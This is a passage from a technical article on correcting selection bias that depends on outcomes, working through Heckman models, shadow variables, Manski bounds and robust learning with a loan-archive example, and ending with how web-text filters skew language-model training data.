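The added term ρσλ is correct for a linear outcome equation, but not for the logistic regression that many classifiers use. William Greene's more general method averages the joint probability of the outcome and selection over many random draws of the error that the two equations share. *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (Mai, Du and colleagues, 2023) points out that unlabeled cases do not directly affect the outcome coefficients when gradient descent is used to optimize this probability.

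BiasCorr brings the unlabeled cases back into training. It trains one model on the labeled cases and uses it to guess the missing labels. A second model estimates each case's probability of having a label, and BiasCorr replaces S = 0 with the average of these probabilities for every unlabeled case. It then trains the final classifier on all cases, using a modified version of Greene's objective.

Mai and colleagues tested BiasCorr on three datasets. They predicted whether someone works for the government or a private employer (Adult), whether a borrower is a good credit risk (German), and how likely a person is to use benzodiazepines (Drug).

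| Test accuracy | Adult | German | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all labels available | 86.57% | 72.67% | 69.08% |
| Logistic regression, selected labels only | 62.44% | 69.33% | 66.78% |
| Greene's method | 62.89% | 69.67% | 66.71% |
| BiasCorr, logistic regression guesses labels | 70.05% | 71.60% | 69.22% |
| BiasCorr, neural network guesses labels | 85.68% | 71.27% | 67.39% |

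These gains are large on Adult and modest elsewhere, but the tests did not involve selection like the loan archive's. In the Adult data, for example, a person had a label only if they had more than 12 years of education. Education was one of the recorded features, so selection was ignorable given all the features. The large gain on Adult also came mostly from using a neural network instead of logistic regression to guess the missing labels.

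Guessing labels this way would do harm in the loan archive, even if the lender still had the application forms for all 2,000 loans. A model trained on the 1,180 known outcomes predicts repayment in both groups, so BiasCorr would label all 820 missing loans as repaid, although 580 of them defaulted. Mai and colleagues prove that their estimate of the loss is less biased than Greene's when the share of missing labels is high enough. They also show that both estimates stay biased even if the models of selection and outcome are accurate.

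Later the same year, Mai and Wu addressed the lack of instruments. Their method, Heckman-FA, chooses which features to leave out of the outcome equation. It looks for a set of features that predicts the selected outcomes well and gives a value of ρ within a range the user chooses. Compared with ordinary regression, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.0218 to 0.0203 on crime rates and from 0.2568 to 0.2504 on defendants' risk scores. The gains are small, and a good fit among selected cases can't prove that an omitted feature has no effect on the outcome.

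Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, replaced the linear outcome equation with an ensemble of neural networks and measured how much an instrument matters. In simulations with ρ = 0.9 and outcome noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, Howe checked how often 90% prediction intervals contained the true outcome for the kinds of input that were less likely to be selected.

| Method | Instrument available | Intervals containing the outcome | Bias of the average prediction |
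|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | Yes | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Ensemble with exact weights based on inputs and instrument | Yes | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Heckman, two steps | Yes | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Heckman, two steps | No | 40.3% | 0.778 |
| Heckman, both equations fitted together | No | 84.7% | 0.582 |

Weighting made the ordinary ensemble worse. It gives the most weight to the few cases that entered the dataset despite being unlikely to, and these had the most unusual errors. The intervals in the last row contained the outcome mainly because they were very wide, so that result is not reassuring.

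Howe also applied Heckman's model to public tables of machine-learning benchmark results, where researchers choose which results to report. No instrument was available, and in 8 of 13 fits the estimate of ρ hit its limit of 1 or −1, which typically means the data can't determine it.

### Shadow variables

A shadow variable is related to the outcome but independent of selection given the outcome and the inputs. Suppose a credit bureau flags 90% of the borrowers in group B who default and 20% of those who repay. The lender knows the flags for all 1,000 loans, and the flags did not affect which files clerks lost.

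| Group B | Defaulted loans in archive | Repaid loans in archive | All loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 162 | 64 | 620 |
| No flag | 18 | 256 | 380 |

Let each defaulted loan in the archive stand for a original loans, and each repaid loan for b. The flag has no effect of its own on survival, so a and b are the same in both rows:

162a + 64b = 620

18a + 256b = 380

Multiplying the second equation by 9 and subtracting the first gives 2,240b = 2,800, so b is 1.25 and a is 3.33. These are 1/0.8 and 1/0.3, the inverses of the true survival probabilities. The 180 defaults in the archive therefore represent 600, and the default rate is 60%. The savings accounts in the earlier example of sparse joint shift worked the same way.

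Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015), in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, explain why this works when the outcome and the shadow variable each have two values. The problem has five unknowns, three for the joint distribution of the shadow variable and the outcome and two for the survival probabilities, and the data provide five independent numbers. The shadow variable must be related to the outcome, or the two equations would contain the same information.

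A flag with two values is not enough for an outcome with three. If loans could be repaid on time, repaid late or defaulted, there would be three unknown weights but still only two equations. For a continuous outcome, *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015) states that we need at least one continuous shadow variable and some further conditions. The usual condition is completeness, which requires the shadow variable to distinguish between outcomes well enough to leave only one solution. Miao and colleagues give their own conditions for a unique solution and prove that many common models, including linear regression with normal errors, satisfy them.

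They give two examples of plausible shadow variables. The first is a parent's report on a child's mental health. In a Connecticut study, the researchers had a parents' report for every child, but some teachers did not return their assessments, perhaps because of what they would have reported. Parents and teachers tend to agree, but once we know the teacher's opinion, the parent's opinion is unlikely to affect whether the teacher responds. The second is a home's original price, which some homeowners in a Chinese survey remembered although they did not know what the home was worth.

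The text of a conversation can also provide one. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, consider customers who contact a help desk but don't rate the service. A language model estimates satisfaction from each transcript. These estimates may be too crude to satisfy completeness, so Chen and colleagues drop that condition and obtain a range of possible averages instead of a single figure. In experiments based on real dialogues, the range was about 89% narrower than without the estimates. The method still assumes that, among customers with the same true rating, the estimate is unrelated to who responds. That assumption could fail if a long, tiring conversation made people less likely to respond and also affected the estimate.

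### Weak and invalid shadow variables

Suppose the flag does slightly affect survival, and defaulted loans in B with a flag survive with probability 0.333 instead of 0.3. The archive then contains 180 such loans instead of 162, and solving the equations gives a default rate of 59.2%, close to the true 60%. If the bureau had raised the flag for 55% of defaulters and 45% of the others, the same small violation would give a default rate of 47.7%. A weak shadow variable makes the two equations nearly identical, so small errors in the counts or the assumptions cause large errors in the result.

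In simulations with 8,000 cases, Bücker (2026, *The price of a weak shadow variable*) computed 95% confidence sets for how strongly selection depended on the outcome. When the shadow variable had a correlation of 0.5 with the part of the outcome that the inputs did not explain, 88.5% of the sets had finite limits. With a correlation of 0.05, only 6.8% did, so the data usually couldn't rule out even extreme dependence.

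Bücker then reanalyzed a study he had coauthored on loan applications to a German bank. The bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and the study used months at the current address as its shadow variable. This variable had almost no effect on acceptance, which made it seem suitable, but it also hardly predicted default, with a test statistic of 0.33 against a usual standard of 10. By the study's estimate, the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for applicants who would repay than for others with the same recorded characteristics. Bücker's approximate 95% range for that figure runs from 1.6 to about 630,000.

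None of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics would have worked better. Four passed the test for having no separate effect on acceptance, but all four were weak predictors of default. In a much larger dataset of 1.8 million applications to the online lender Lending Club, all six characteristics failed that test. The credit score, the best predictor of default among them, influenced acceptance about five times as strongly as it predicted default.

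Bücker proves that this was not a coincidence. A scorecard affects acceptance only through the score, so if changing a characteristic changes the score, it also changes the chance of acceptance, even among applicants with the same outcome. A valid shadow variable therefore cannot affect the score, and in a scorecard built to predict default, a characteristic has no effect on the score only if it doesn't help predict default.

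There are a few ways around this. The scorecard may be too simple to use a characteristic in the form that matters. A linear score, for example, can't represent a characteristic for which default is most common at both very low and very high values. The analyst may also be interested in a different outcome or population from the one the scorecard was built for. Missing only part of a characteristic's effect is not enough. In Bücker's simulations, shrinking the part the scorecard could use did not make the characteristic any more suitable until that part was gone.

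This result is about lenders' decisions, so it doesn't rule out a shadow variable for the loan archive, where clerks lost files after the loans had ended. A flag from an outside credit bureau is a reasonable candidate if nobody pulled flagged files for review. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) says that finding a shadow variable is hard even in simple settings, and advises researchers to check how their results change with the choice of variable.

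### Privileged information

Sometimes we know why selection depended on the outcome, but can't use that knowledge when we make predictions. *Correcting for Selection Bias and Missing Response in Regression using Privileged Information* (Boeken, de Kroon and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that consults an expert about each applicant. The expert's advice influences who gets a loan and also predicts default. The lender wants a new model that works from the digital application alone, because expert advice is expensive. If the lender recorded the past advice, it can use those records in training to remove the bias.

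Information of this kind, available in training but not at prediction, is called privileged information. Boeken and colleagues assume that selection is independent of the outcome given the inputs X and the privileged variable Z. They also require every combination of X and Z in the population to have some chance of selection. It follows that

E[Y|X] = E[ E[Y | X, Z, S=1] | X ]

The inner average is correct because selection is ignorable once we condition on Z. The outer average then removes Z using its distribution in the whole population, not in the selected data.

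In the loan archive, the branch could serve as Z. Suppose the archive recorded it, and the lender wants a model for applicants who have not yet been assigned to a branch. In group B, 135 of the 450 surviving files from careful branches show a default (30%), as do 45 of the 50 from careless branches (90%). If the lender also knows that each kind of branch made half of B's loans, it can average 30% and 90% to get the true default rate of 60%, without recovering any of the lost outcomes.

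Boeken and colleagues compare three ways of doing this with many inputs:

- **Repeated regression** predicts the outcome from X and Z using the selected cases. It then applies these predictions to a sample of X and Z from the whole population, and fits a second model that predicts them from X alone.
- **Importance weighting** fits one model on the selected cases and gives each a weight of P(S=1)/P(S=1|x,z).
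- **A doubly robust method** starts with repeated regression and uses weighting to correct its remaining errors. With enough data, it is right if either part is right.

They tested these methods on 27,500 simulated datasets and on 500 biased versions of a dataset of Boston house prices. The table gives the average squared error on unselected test data.

| Method | Simulations | House prices |
|---|---|---|
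| No correction | 3.11 | 1.23 |
| Repeated regression | 2.01 | 0.71 |
| Importance weighting, estimated weights | 4.18 | 1.75 |
| Doubly robust, estimated weights | 4.51 | 2.43 |
| Trained without selection | 0.98 | 0.45 |

Weighting was worse than no correction, mainly because of inputs with no selected cases. In the simulations where X affected selection, weighting was slightly more accurate than repeated regression within the range of the selected inputs (an error of 1.27 against 1.46). Outside that range, weighting had an error of 10.81, compared with 2.89 for repeated regression. Repeated regression can do better there because Z may predict the outcome well even for inputs that never had a label. This advantage would shrink if Z were a poor predictor.

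Repeated regression was the better model, but validation on selected data would have favored the uncorrected one. With the true weights, the estimated error was 1.25 for repeated regression and 0.91 for the uncorrected model. Boeken and colleagues conclude that a random, unselected sample of inputs and outcomes is a much more reliable test.

The method also fails if Z does not capture everything that links selection to the outcome. A doctor who decides whom to scan may write down slurred speech and pale skin but not a general impression that something is wrong. No one can tell from the data whether such notes are complete.

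### Several samples with known selection rules

If we know the selection probability s(x,y), we can weight each record by 1/s(x,y), as in the earlier discussion of loss correction. This fails when the selection rule excludes some kinds of record altogether. Several samples with different known rules can then help, if some include the kinds of record that others exclude.

Suppose 50% of a lender's loans are repaid on time, 20% are repaid late and 30% end in default. One department keeps a file of loans that were repaid, on time or late. The collections department keeps a file of loans that were repaid late or ended in default. We draw 700 loans from each file.

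| | Repaid on time | Repaid late | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid loans file | 500 | 200 | 0 |
| Collections file | 0 | 280 | 420 |

The first sample has 2.5 on-time loans for every late one, and the second has 1.5 defaults for every late one. Neither sample alone gives the default rate, but together they imply that on-time, late and defaulted loans are in the ratio 2.5 to 1 to 1.5, which matches the true proportions of 50%, 20% and 30%.

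Yehuda Vardi worked out the general method in the 1980s, and Stephan Clémençon and Pierre Laforgue later adapted it to training predictive models. If sample k has nₖ records and its rule keeps a record z with relative probability sₖ(z), the weight of that record in the pooled data is proportional to

1 / Σₖ [nₖ sₖ(z) / Wₖ]

where Wₖ is the average of sₖ over the population. The Wₖ are unknown at first, but they must agree with the averages that the weighted data give, and this determines them up to a common factor. In the example they are 0.7 and 0.5. A late loan, which could have come from either file, then gets less weight than an on-time loan or a default.

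The samples must overlap, directly or through a chain of other samples. If the collections department had kept only defaults, nothing would connect the two files, and any default rate would be consistent with the data. The selection rules we assume must also be correct. If collections had discarded half of its late loans without our knowledge, we would see three defaults for every late loan and estimate a default rate of 46% instead of 30%.

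The method suits cases where someone designed the selection, such as a survey that oversamples certain people. It is of little use for the loan archive, where nobody knows the selection rule.

### Truncated samples

Knowing the shape of a distribution can make up for having no information about the missing cases. Suppose exam scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and a file contains only the scores above 50, which average 58. If the whole class averaged 60, the scores above 50 would average 62.9, which is higher than the 58 in the file. If the class averaged 50, they would average 50 + 10 × 0.798, or 58. So the class average is 50, and half of the students are missing from the file.

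This is an old idea, but it was hard to apply to data with many variables. In 2018, Constantinos Daskalakis, Manolis Zampetakis and co-authors showed how to do it efficiently for a normal distribution with any number of dimensions. Their algorithm guesses the mean and covariance, simulates cases, discards those the selection rule would exclude, and adjusts the guess until the remaining ones match the data. They proved that the data and computing time it needs grow only polynomially with the number of dimensions.

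The algorithm must be able to check whether any point would have entered the dataset, and the selection rule must keep a reasonable share of the population. The same group extended the approach to linear regression in which selection depends on the outcome, as in Winship and Mare's study of people who earn less than $15,000. Zampetakis and others also showed that the mean and variances of a normal distribution can be recovered when the rule is unknown, provided the boundary between selected and excluded cases is not too complicated.

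This correction depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. The same exam scores could be the complete results of a class in which nobody scored below 50, and then the true average would be 58. The loan archive offers no such shape to use, because its outcome has only two values.

### Self-selected samples

Selection can also hide all but the best of several outcomes. Suppose everyone in a town can work in fishing or in farming, and each person chooses whichever pays more. If wages in each job would average $20 an hour with a standard deviation of $6, and a person's two wages are independent, the wages we observe will average $23.39. Using them to predict what a randomly chosen person would earn from fishing would give estimates that are too high on average.

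*Linear Regression with Self-Selection Bias in Polynomial Time* (2026) describes the general problem. Each of k options has its own linear equation,

Yᵢ = wᵢX + bᵢ + ξᵢ

where wᵢ and bᵢ are coefficients and ξᵢ is noise. We see only the inputs X and the largest of the k outcomes, and may not know which option produced it. The aim is to recover all k equations. They can be recovered only up to their order, so we might learn what both jobs pay without learning which is fishing.

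Daskalakis, Zampetakis and two co-authors gave an algorithm for this problem in 2023, assuming normally distributed inputs and noise, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of options. *Can SGD Select Good Fishermen?* (2025) gave a faster one that starts from a rough solution and improves it step by step. With k options, its running time still included a term that grows roughly as k to the power of k, which is 10 billion for ten options. *Linear Regression with Self-Selection Bias in Polynomial Time* removed that term, and the data and time its algorithm needs grow only polynomially with the number of inputs, the number of options and the required accuracy. It also covers the case where all the options share the same noise.

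These algorithms make a correction computationally feasible, but it still requires the same assumptions. One is that people choose the option with the highest outcome. If some people choose farming because they get seasick, the observed wage is not always the higher of their two possible wages, and the recovered equations will be wrong.

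## What can be concluded without those assumptions?

When our assumptions are too weak to determine a single answer, we can still work out the range of answers consistent with the data. Economists call this partial identification. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) describes sharp bounds on such a range as the tightest possible given the model and the data.

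### Worst-case bounds

Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, derived bounds that assume nothing about why outcomes are missing. The default rate in a group is an average over its surviving and lost loans:

P(default|x) = P(default|x, S=1) P(S=1|x) + P(default|x, S=0) P(S=0|x)

If we know how many loans are missing, the only unknown on the right is P(default|x, S=0), the default rate among the missing loans. This rate must lie between 0 and 1, so setting it to 0 gives the lower bound and setting it to 1 gives the upper bound.

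Suppose the lender knows that it made 1,000 loans to each group. Group A has 40 known defaults and 320 loans with lost records, so between 40 and 360 of its borrowers defaulted, or 4% to 36%. Group B has 180 known defaults and 500 loans with lost records, so its default rate is between 18% and 68%. For both groups together, the range is 11% to 52%. Each range is as wide as the share of loans with lost records, so an archive ten times as large, with the same survival rates, would give the same ranges.

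Manski applied the bounds to a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men in December 1985 and found only 64 of them six months later, 21 of whom had a home. Between 21 and 63 of the 106 therefore had a home, or 20% to 59%. The interviewers found 14 of 31 women, 3 of whom had a home, which gives 10% to 65%. With so few people, sampling error adds uncertainty.

The method needs an outcome with known limits. It gives no upper bound on an average wage, because the missing wages could be arbitrarily high. But it does bound the share of people who earn less than any given amount, because that share must be between 0 and 1 among the people whose wages are missing.

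Comparisons between groups are less certain than each group's rate. B's default rate could be anywhere from 18 points below A's to 64 points above it, so we can't tell from the worst-case bounds which group is riskier. The bounds are also correct only if the lender's loan counts and recorded outcomes are. Manski (2003) points out in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* that inference always requires assumptions about the population and the sampling process.

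### A limit on selection

A mild assumption can narrow these ranges considerably. Suppose that, within each group, repaid loans were between 1 and 4 times as likely to be kept as defaulted ones. By the odds identity, the true odds of default are then between 1 and 4 times the observed odds. In A the observed odds are 0.0625, so the default rate is between 5.9% and 20%. In B they are 0.5625, which gives a range of 36% to 69.2%. The worst-case bound lowers B's upper limit to 68%, because the archive has 320 repaid loans from B and a default rate of 69.2% would mean that only 308 of B's borrowers had repaid.

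B is now clearly the riskier group. If we had assumed only that repaid loans were at least as likely to survive as defaulted ones, A's default rate would be at most 36% and B's at least 36%, so B would be at least as risky as A.

The odds identity doesn't require the number of missing cases, so it can help when the worst-case bounds are useless. Only about one American adult in a thousand answered the Delphi-Facebook vaccination survey in a given week, so the worst-case bounds would run from almost 0 to almost 100%. If vaccinated people were between 1 and 3 times as likely to respond as unvaccinated people, a survey figure of 67% would mean a true rate between 40% and 67%.

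However, the range misses the true rate if the assumed limit is too low. In A, repaid loans were 4 times as likely to survive. If we had assumed a maximum of 3, the range would have been 5.9% to 15.8%, which looks more precise but excludes the true rate of 20%.

### Where the limit can come from

The limit can't be estimated from the archive, because the records fit a world with ignorable selection as well as they fit the actual one. Even with the loan counts, the ratio in A could be as high as 9, if the lender kept every repaid record and lost 320 of 360 defaults. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the inability to get such a limit from the data as a limitation of all sensitivity analysis, which studies how conclusions change as an assumption weakens.

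The limit has to come from knowledge of how cases entered the dataset, or from other data. If another branch of the lender lost files in the same way but still has its accounts, we can measure the ratio there. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, suggest a similar check for data from two hospitals: train models on one hospital's patients under different limits, see which work well at the other, then swap the hospitals. This indicates a plausible size for the limit, although the target population may differ from the training data more than the two hospitals differ from each other.

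When only one dataset is available, they suggest using the shift in recorded inputs as a benchmark. That could mislead someone with the loan archive, because survival differs by a factor of only 1.36 between the groups (68% against 50%) but by a factor of 4 between repaid and defaulted loans within A.

Another approach is to bound the bias that an unrecorded factor could cause. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* does this based on how well the factor would predict the outcome and how well it would predict selection. In the loan archive, the factor could be the branch. Researchers still have to judge what values are plausible for these two quantities.

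Assumptions that sound mild can be false. Economists who study how job training affects wages see wages only for people with jobs. Lee bounds, a common method for this problem, assume that training affects employment in only one direction, so if it helps some people into work, it keeps nobody out. *Better Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) shows that this assumption fails for JobCorps, a US training program, and replaces it with a weaker one that allows the direction to vary with people's recorded characteristics.

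### Using known totals

Facts about the population can narrow the range without a guess about how strong the selection is. In *Statistical Inference Under Constrained Selection Bias*, Cortes-Gomez, Dulce and colleagues (2023) consider every way of weighting the dataset that reproduces certain known population averages, then compute the smallest and largest values those weightings give for the quantity of interest. If that quantity is a simple average and the weights can take any nonnegative values, this is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.

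Suppose the lender's annual report gives an overall default rate of 40%. The groups are equally large, so their default rates must average 40%. If B's rate is at most 68%, A's is at least 12%, and if A's is at most 20%, B's is at least 60%. The table shows how the ranges shrink as we add information.

| What we know or assume | Default rate in A | Default rate in B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans made to each group | 4–36% | 18–68% | 11–52% |
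| Also, repaid loans at least as likely to be kept | 5.9–36% | 36–68% | 20.9–52% |
| Also, at most 4 times as likely | 5.9–20% | 36–68% | 20.9–44% |
| Also, an overall default rate of 40% | 12–20% | 60–68% | 40% |

Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and US census records. In the census data, they made selection depend on citizenship and veteran status, and estimated quantities such as the employment rate among women. The bounds always contained the true value. In most settings they were narrower than bounds based on the exact statistical distance between the dataset and the population, a distance nobody would know in practice. When the method used the fact that only certain variables affected selection, the bounds were often close to a single value. That restriction wouldn't help with the loan archive, where selection depends on both recorded variables.

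*A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) applies a similar approach to experimental results. It computes the smallest and largest effects in a target population among all models that reproduce the study's findings and satisfy the researcher's restrictions. For outcomes with known limits, the true range can be narrower than the computed one, as with the cap on B's default rate. Under some restrictions, the possible effects form several separate ranges.

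### A classifier for poor overlap

Sometimes we need one prediction instead of a range. A minimax method chooses the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss over a set of distributions that the researcher considers possible. The protection it gives depends on which distributions are in that set.

Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, assume covariate shift, despite the title. Their concern is poor overlap, where inputs that are common in the population are rare in the dataset. They measure error by log loss, which heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. Their set contains every rule for P(y|x) that reproduces chosen averages from the training data, such as the average age of the patients with a disease. The classifier with the smallest worst-case log loss in the target population has the form

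P̂(y|x) ∝ exp( [P̃(x)/P(x)] × θ·f(x,y) )

where f lists the features whose averages must match and θ contains the fitted coefficients. The ratio P̃(x)/P(x) is the inverse of the usual importance weight. At inputs that are rare in the dataset it is close to zero, so all outcomes get nearly equal probabilities. Importance weighting would instead give the few examples there a large influence on the model.

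The robust classifier was tested on four public datasets, using 50 biased samples of each, with selection that depended only on the inputs. The log loss was scaled so that a 50/50 guess on every case would score 1, with lower scores being better. The robust classifier scored below 1 on all four datasets. Ordinary and reweighted logistic regression scored above 1 on three, even with heavy regularization, but beat the robust classifier on the fourth, which contains nursery school applications. The patterns they learned from the training data happened to carry over there, so the robust classifier's caution was a disadvantage.

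This method offers no protection for the loan archive. If the averages to match include each group's default rate, the only rule in the set predicts 5.9% for A and 36% for B. Other robust methods also exclude this problem by assumption. For example, the model in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) allows interventions on the inputs but not on the outcome.

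### Learning under bounded selection on unrecorded factors

Sahoo and colleagues allow P(y|x) to change. They assume that

1/Γ ≤ P(S=1|x,y) / P(S=1|x) ≤ Γ

for some number Γ that the researcher chooses. Recorded inputs can affect selection to any extent, but at a given input, the outcome can raise or lower the chance of selection by at most a factor of Γ. Selection is ignorable if Γ is 1. The loan archive requires a Γ of at least 3.4, because defaults in A survive with probability 0.2, against 0.68 for all loans in A.

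They aim to minimize the largest average loss over all target distributions that could have produced the training data under this limit. With a Γ of 3.4, A's default rate could be between 1.7% and 20%, and B's between 10.6% and 81.2%. With squared-error loss, the minimax prediction is the value in each range closest to 50%, which is 20% for A and 50% for B. These are cautious predictions, not estimates of the true rates. A's prediction matches its true rate only because that rate is at the upper end of the range.

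For continuous outcomes, the worst case gives a weight of Γ to the outcomes with the largest losses at each input and 1/Γ to the rest. With a Γ of 4, the worst fifth of outcomes get a weight of 4 and the others a weight of 1/4. Sahoo and colleagues prove that we can find the minimax predictor by minimizing a modified loss on the training data:

L/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ)a(x) + (Γ − 1/Γ) max(L − a(x), 0)

Here L is the ordinary loss and a(x) is the threshold between the worst outcomes and the rest. A second neural network learns a(x) alongside the predictor. If the predictor is flexible enough to treat each input separately, the method doesn't need to know the target population's inputs. A simple model, such as a straight line, also needs input weights. Under smoothness conditions, the trained predictor approaches the best worst-case predictor about as fast as ordinary regression approaches its own target.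 The method doesn't protect the user if the true selection exceeds Γ.

They ran two experiments with real records. In the first, they predicted how long 19,571 intensive-care patients would stay, after resampling the training data so that selection depended on the length of stay. As Γ rose from 2 to 16, the error on the original population fell, while the error on data like the training set rose. A version that limited selection overall, instead of at each input, behaved much like ordinary training. Much of the protection it adds is against a population with more hard-to-predict inputs, which does little to help choose a prediction for any one input.

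In a second, more realistic experiment, Sahoo and colleagues trained models to predict anxiety and depression scores from the 2021 Household Pulse Survey, where at most 10% of people responded, and tested them on a telephone survey with a 44% response rate. Raising Γ reduced the loss on the telephone survey up to a point, after which the loss rose again. The comparison is imperfect because the telephone survey asked a different mental health question, so they had to convert its answers into the same score. Finding the best Γ also required outcomes from the telephone survey.

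*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) studies this trade-off mathematically. Earlier worst-case guarantees only weaken as the set of possible distributions grows, so they can't show when more caution would help. The paper instead bounds the loss in the target population itself, accounting for both the lower sensitivity to shifts and the performance lost through caution. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) applies the limit Γ to choosing treatments. One of its objectives is to minimize the largest possible regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best policy for the target population.

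Protection against selection can conflict with protection against corrupted records. Methods for corrupted data reduce the influence of unusual cases, which may be errors. Sahoo and colleagues' method increases their influence, because a few cases with large losses may represent many missing ones. A method for corrupted data might treat A's 40 defaults as clerical mistakes, when they represent 200.

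### Where the predicted class is safe

The worst-case bounds can also show where selection can't have changed the likelier outcome. The archive has 640 repaid loans out of the 1,000 made to A, so most of A's borrowers repaid, whatever happened to the lost loans. Hein's chapter in the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues gives a general condition. In terms of the observed margin m(x), the majority outcome in the dataset is also the majority in the population if

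|m(x)| ≥ [1 − P(S=1|x)] / P(S=1|x)

In A the margin is 0.88 and the right side is 0.47, so the prediction of repayment is safe. In B the margin is 0.28 and the right side is 1. The condition is useful only where more than half of the cases entered the dataset. (Hein's text misprints this as less than half.)

We can check the condition with unlabeled data from the target population if we also know the overall selected share. In the archive, 57.6% of loans are from A, against 50% in the population, and 59% of all loans survived, so 0.576 × 0.59 / 0.5, or 68%, of A's loans survived. Without the 59%, we could tell only that A's loans survived more often than B's. A bank that keeps its rejected applications knows the overall share, but researchers running a medical trial may not if they don't record who declined to take part.

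Input weighting reduces the influence of these safe regions, because it gives the lowest weights to inputs whose cases survived most often. We can be most confident of the majority outcome at those inputs.

A limit on selection also limits how much error the wrong classifier can add. If repaid loans were at most 4 times as likely to survive as defaulted ones, B's default rate is at most 68%. At that rate, predicting repayment for B would be wrong for 68% of its borrowers, and predicting default would be wrong for 32%. Since B is half of the population, the wrong classifier adds at most 18 percentage points to the overall error, compared with the actual figure of 10.

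### Decisions that wide bounds can settle

Whether a range is too wide to use depends on the decision, though when Manski derived his bounds, economists generally believed that bounds were hard to estimate and rarely informative. A lender that rejects anyone with more than a 10% chance of default can reject B's borrowers using B's range of 18% to 68%, because even the lowest possible rate is too high. The same range doesn't show whether most of B's borrowers repay, and A's range of 4% to 36% doesn't show whether A's borrowers meet the 10% limit.

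Cortes-Gomez and colleagues used bounds to compare the risk of hospitalization across racial groups, using over five million insurance claims from COVID-19 patients. People with poor access to health care tend to seek it only when they are very ill, so claims data can exaggerate their risk. The researchers therefore allowed selection to depend on race, income and hospitalization, and used official figures for each group's infections and hospital admissions. The bounds still showed a higher risk for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients than for white patients of similar age and health. This result cannot be checked against a known true value, and it depends on the official figures and the chosen model of selection.

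When a range doesn't settle a decision, it can show how much more information is needed. To reject A's borrowers under the 10% limit, the lender needs at least 101 known defaults among the 1,000 loans, and the archive has 40. About half of A's lost loans defaulted, so looking up about 122 of them should reveal the other 61. The lender wouldn't have to choose these loans at random, because 101 known defaults put the rate above 10% whatever happened to the rest.

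## Where does selection on outcomes occur in training language models?

Developers first train a language model to predict each word of a text from the words before it, usually on a huge collection of web pages. They then train it on worked answers and on people's ratings of its responses. They select data at every stage, mostly on purpose. For example, a developer who deletes spam does not want a correction that restores it. Selection is therefore a bias only relative to a stated target distribution, or to a trait the developer did not mean to change.

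Suppose a web crawl contains 500 junk pages and 500 good ones, and 100 of the good pages are in a regional dialect. A filter removes all the junk, but it keeps only 45% of the good dialect pages, compared with 90% of the other good pages. That leaves 45 dialect pages out of 405, or 11%. If the target is the whole crawl, the missing junk is a selection bias. If the target is all good pages, removing the junk is correct, but the dialect's share should be 20%. A developer could also define the target as whatever the filter keeps, but by that definition no filter would be biased.

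Filters can also select on the outcome. When a model predicts the next word, the input is the text up to that point and the outcome is what follows. A filter scores the whole page, so whether it keeps the page can depend on both. Suppose 1,000 pages answer the same question about sexual health, 400 in plain anatomical terms and 600 in euphemisms. If a filter removes 70% of the plain answers and 5% of the euphemistic ones, 120 plain and 570 euphemistic answers remain, and the plain share falls from 40% to 17%. Weighting by question can't correct this shift, because every page has the same question.

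### Filtering web text

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which removes any page that contains a listed word. Other filters give each page a score, and developers keep the pages above a threshold. *Data Caricatures* (2025) evaluated 16 filters on African American Language. It describes some classifiers that measure how closely a page resembles a source chosen as good, such as Wikipedia, and others that predict toxicity. Some newer filters use a language model to rate quality directly.

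Good pages can score badly on these measures. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 finding by Dodge and colleagues that blocklists of sexual terms suppress non-pornographic writing by queer people and sex educators, along with harmless mentions of body parts. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), Gururangan and colleagues found in 2022 that filters trained on Wikipedia and a similar reference collection tend to favor text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. The filter in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) scores Somali pages by how many of their five-character sequences also occur in a sample of Wikipedia. This lowers the scores of news stories with many Somali names, although unfamiliar names don't make a story worse.

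Stranisci and colleagues audited four filters on English sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin, taken from a 2024 web crawl. A blocklist of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged a smaller share of the sentences about transgender people (3.5%, compared with 5.7% for cisgender people) because it lacks vocabulary associated with transgender people.

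However, they calculated these rates only among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, which can create a difference by itself. Suppose there are 10,000 sentences about each group, and the sexual-term blocklist flags 100 in each. The other filters flag another 100 about cisgender people, but only 30 about transgender people. Among the flagged sentences, the blocklist's rate is then 100 in 200, or 50%, for cisgender people and 100 in 130, or 77%, for transgender people. These rates are close to the audit's figures, even though this blocklist flags 1% of all sentences about each group. The real one may well flag transgender people more often, as Dodge and colleagues' findings suggest, but we would need the rates among all sentences to know.

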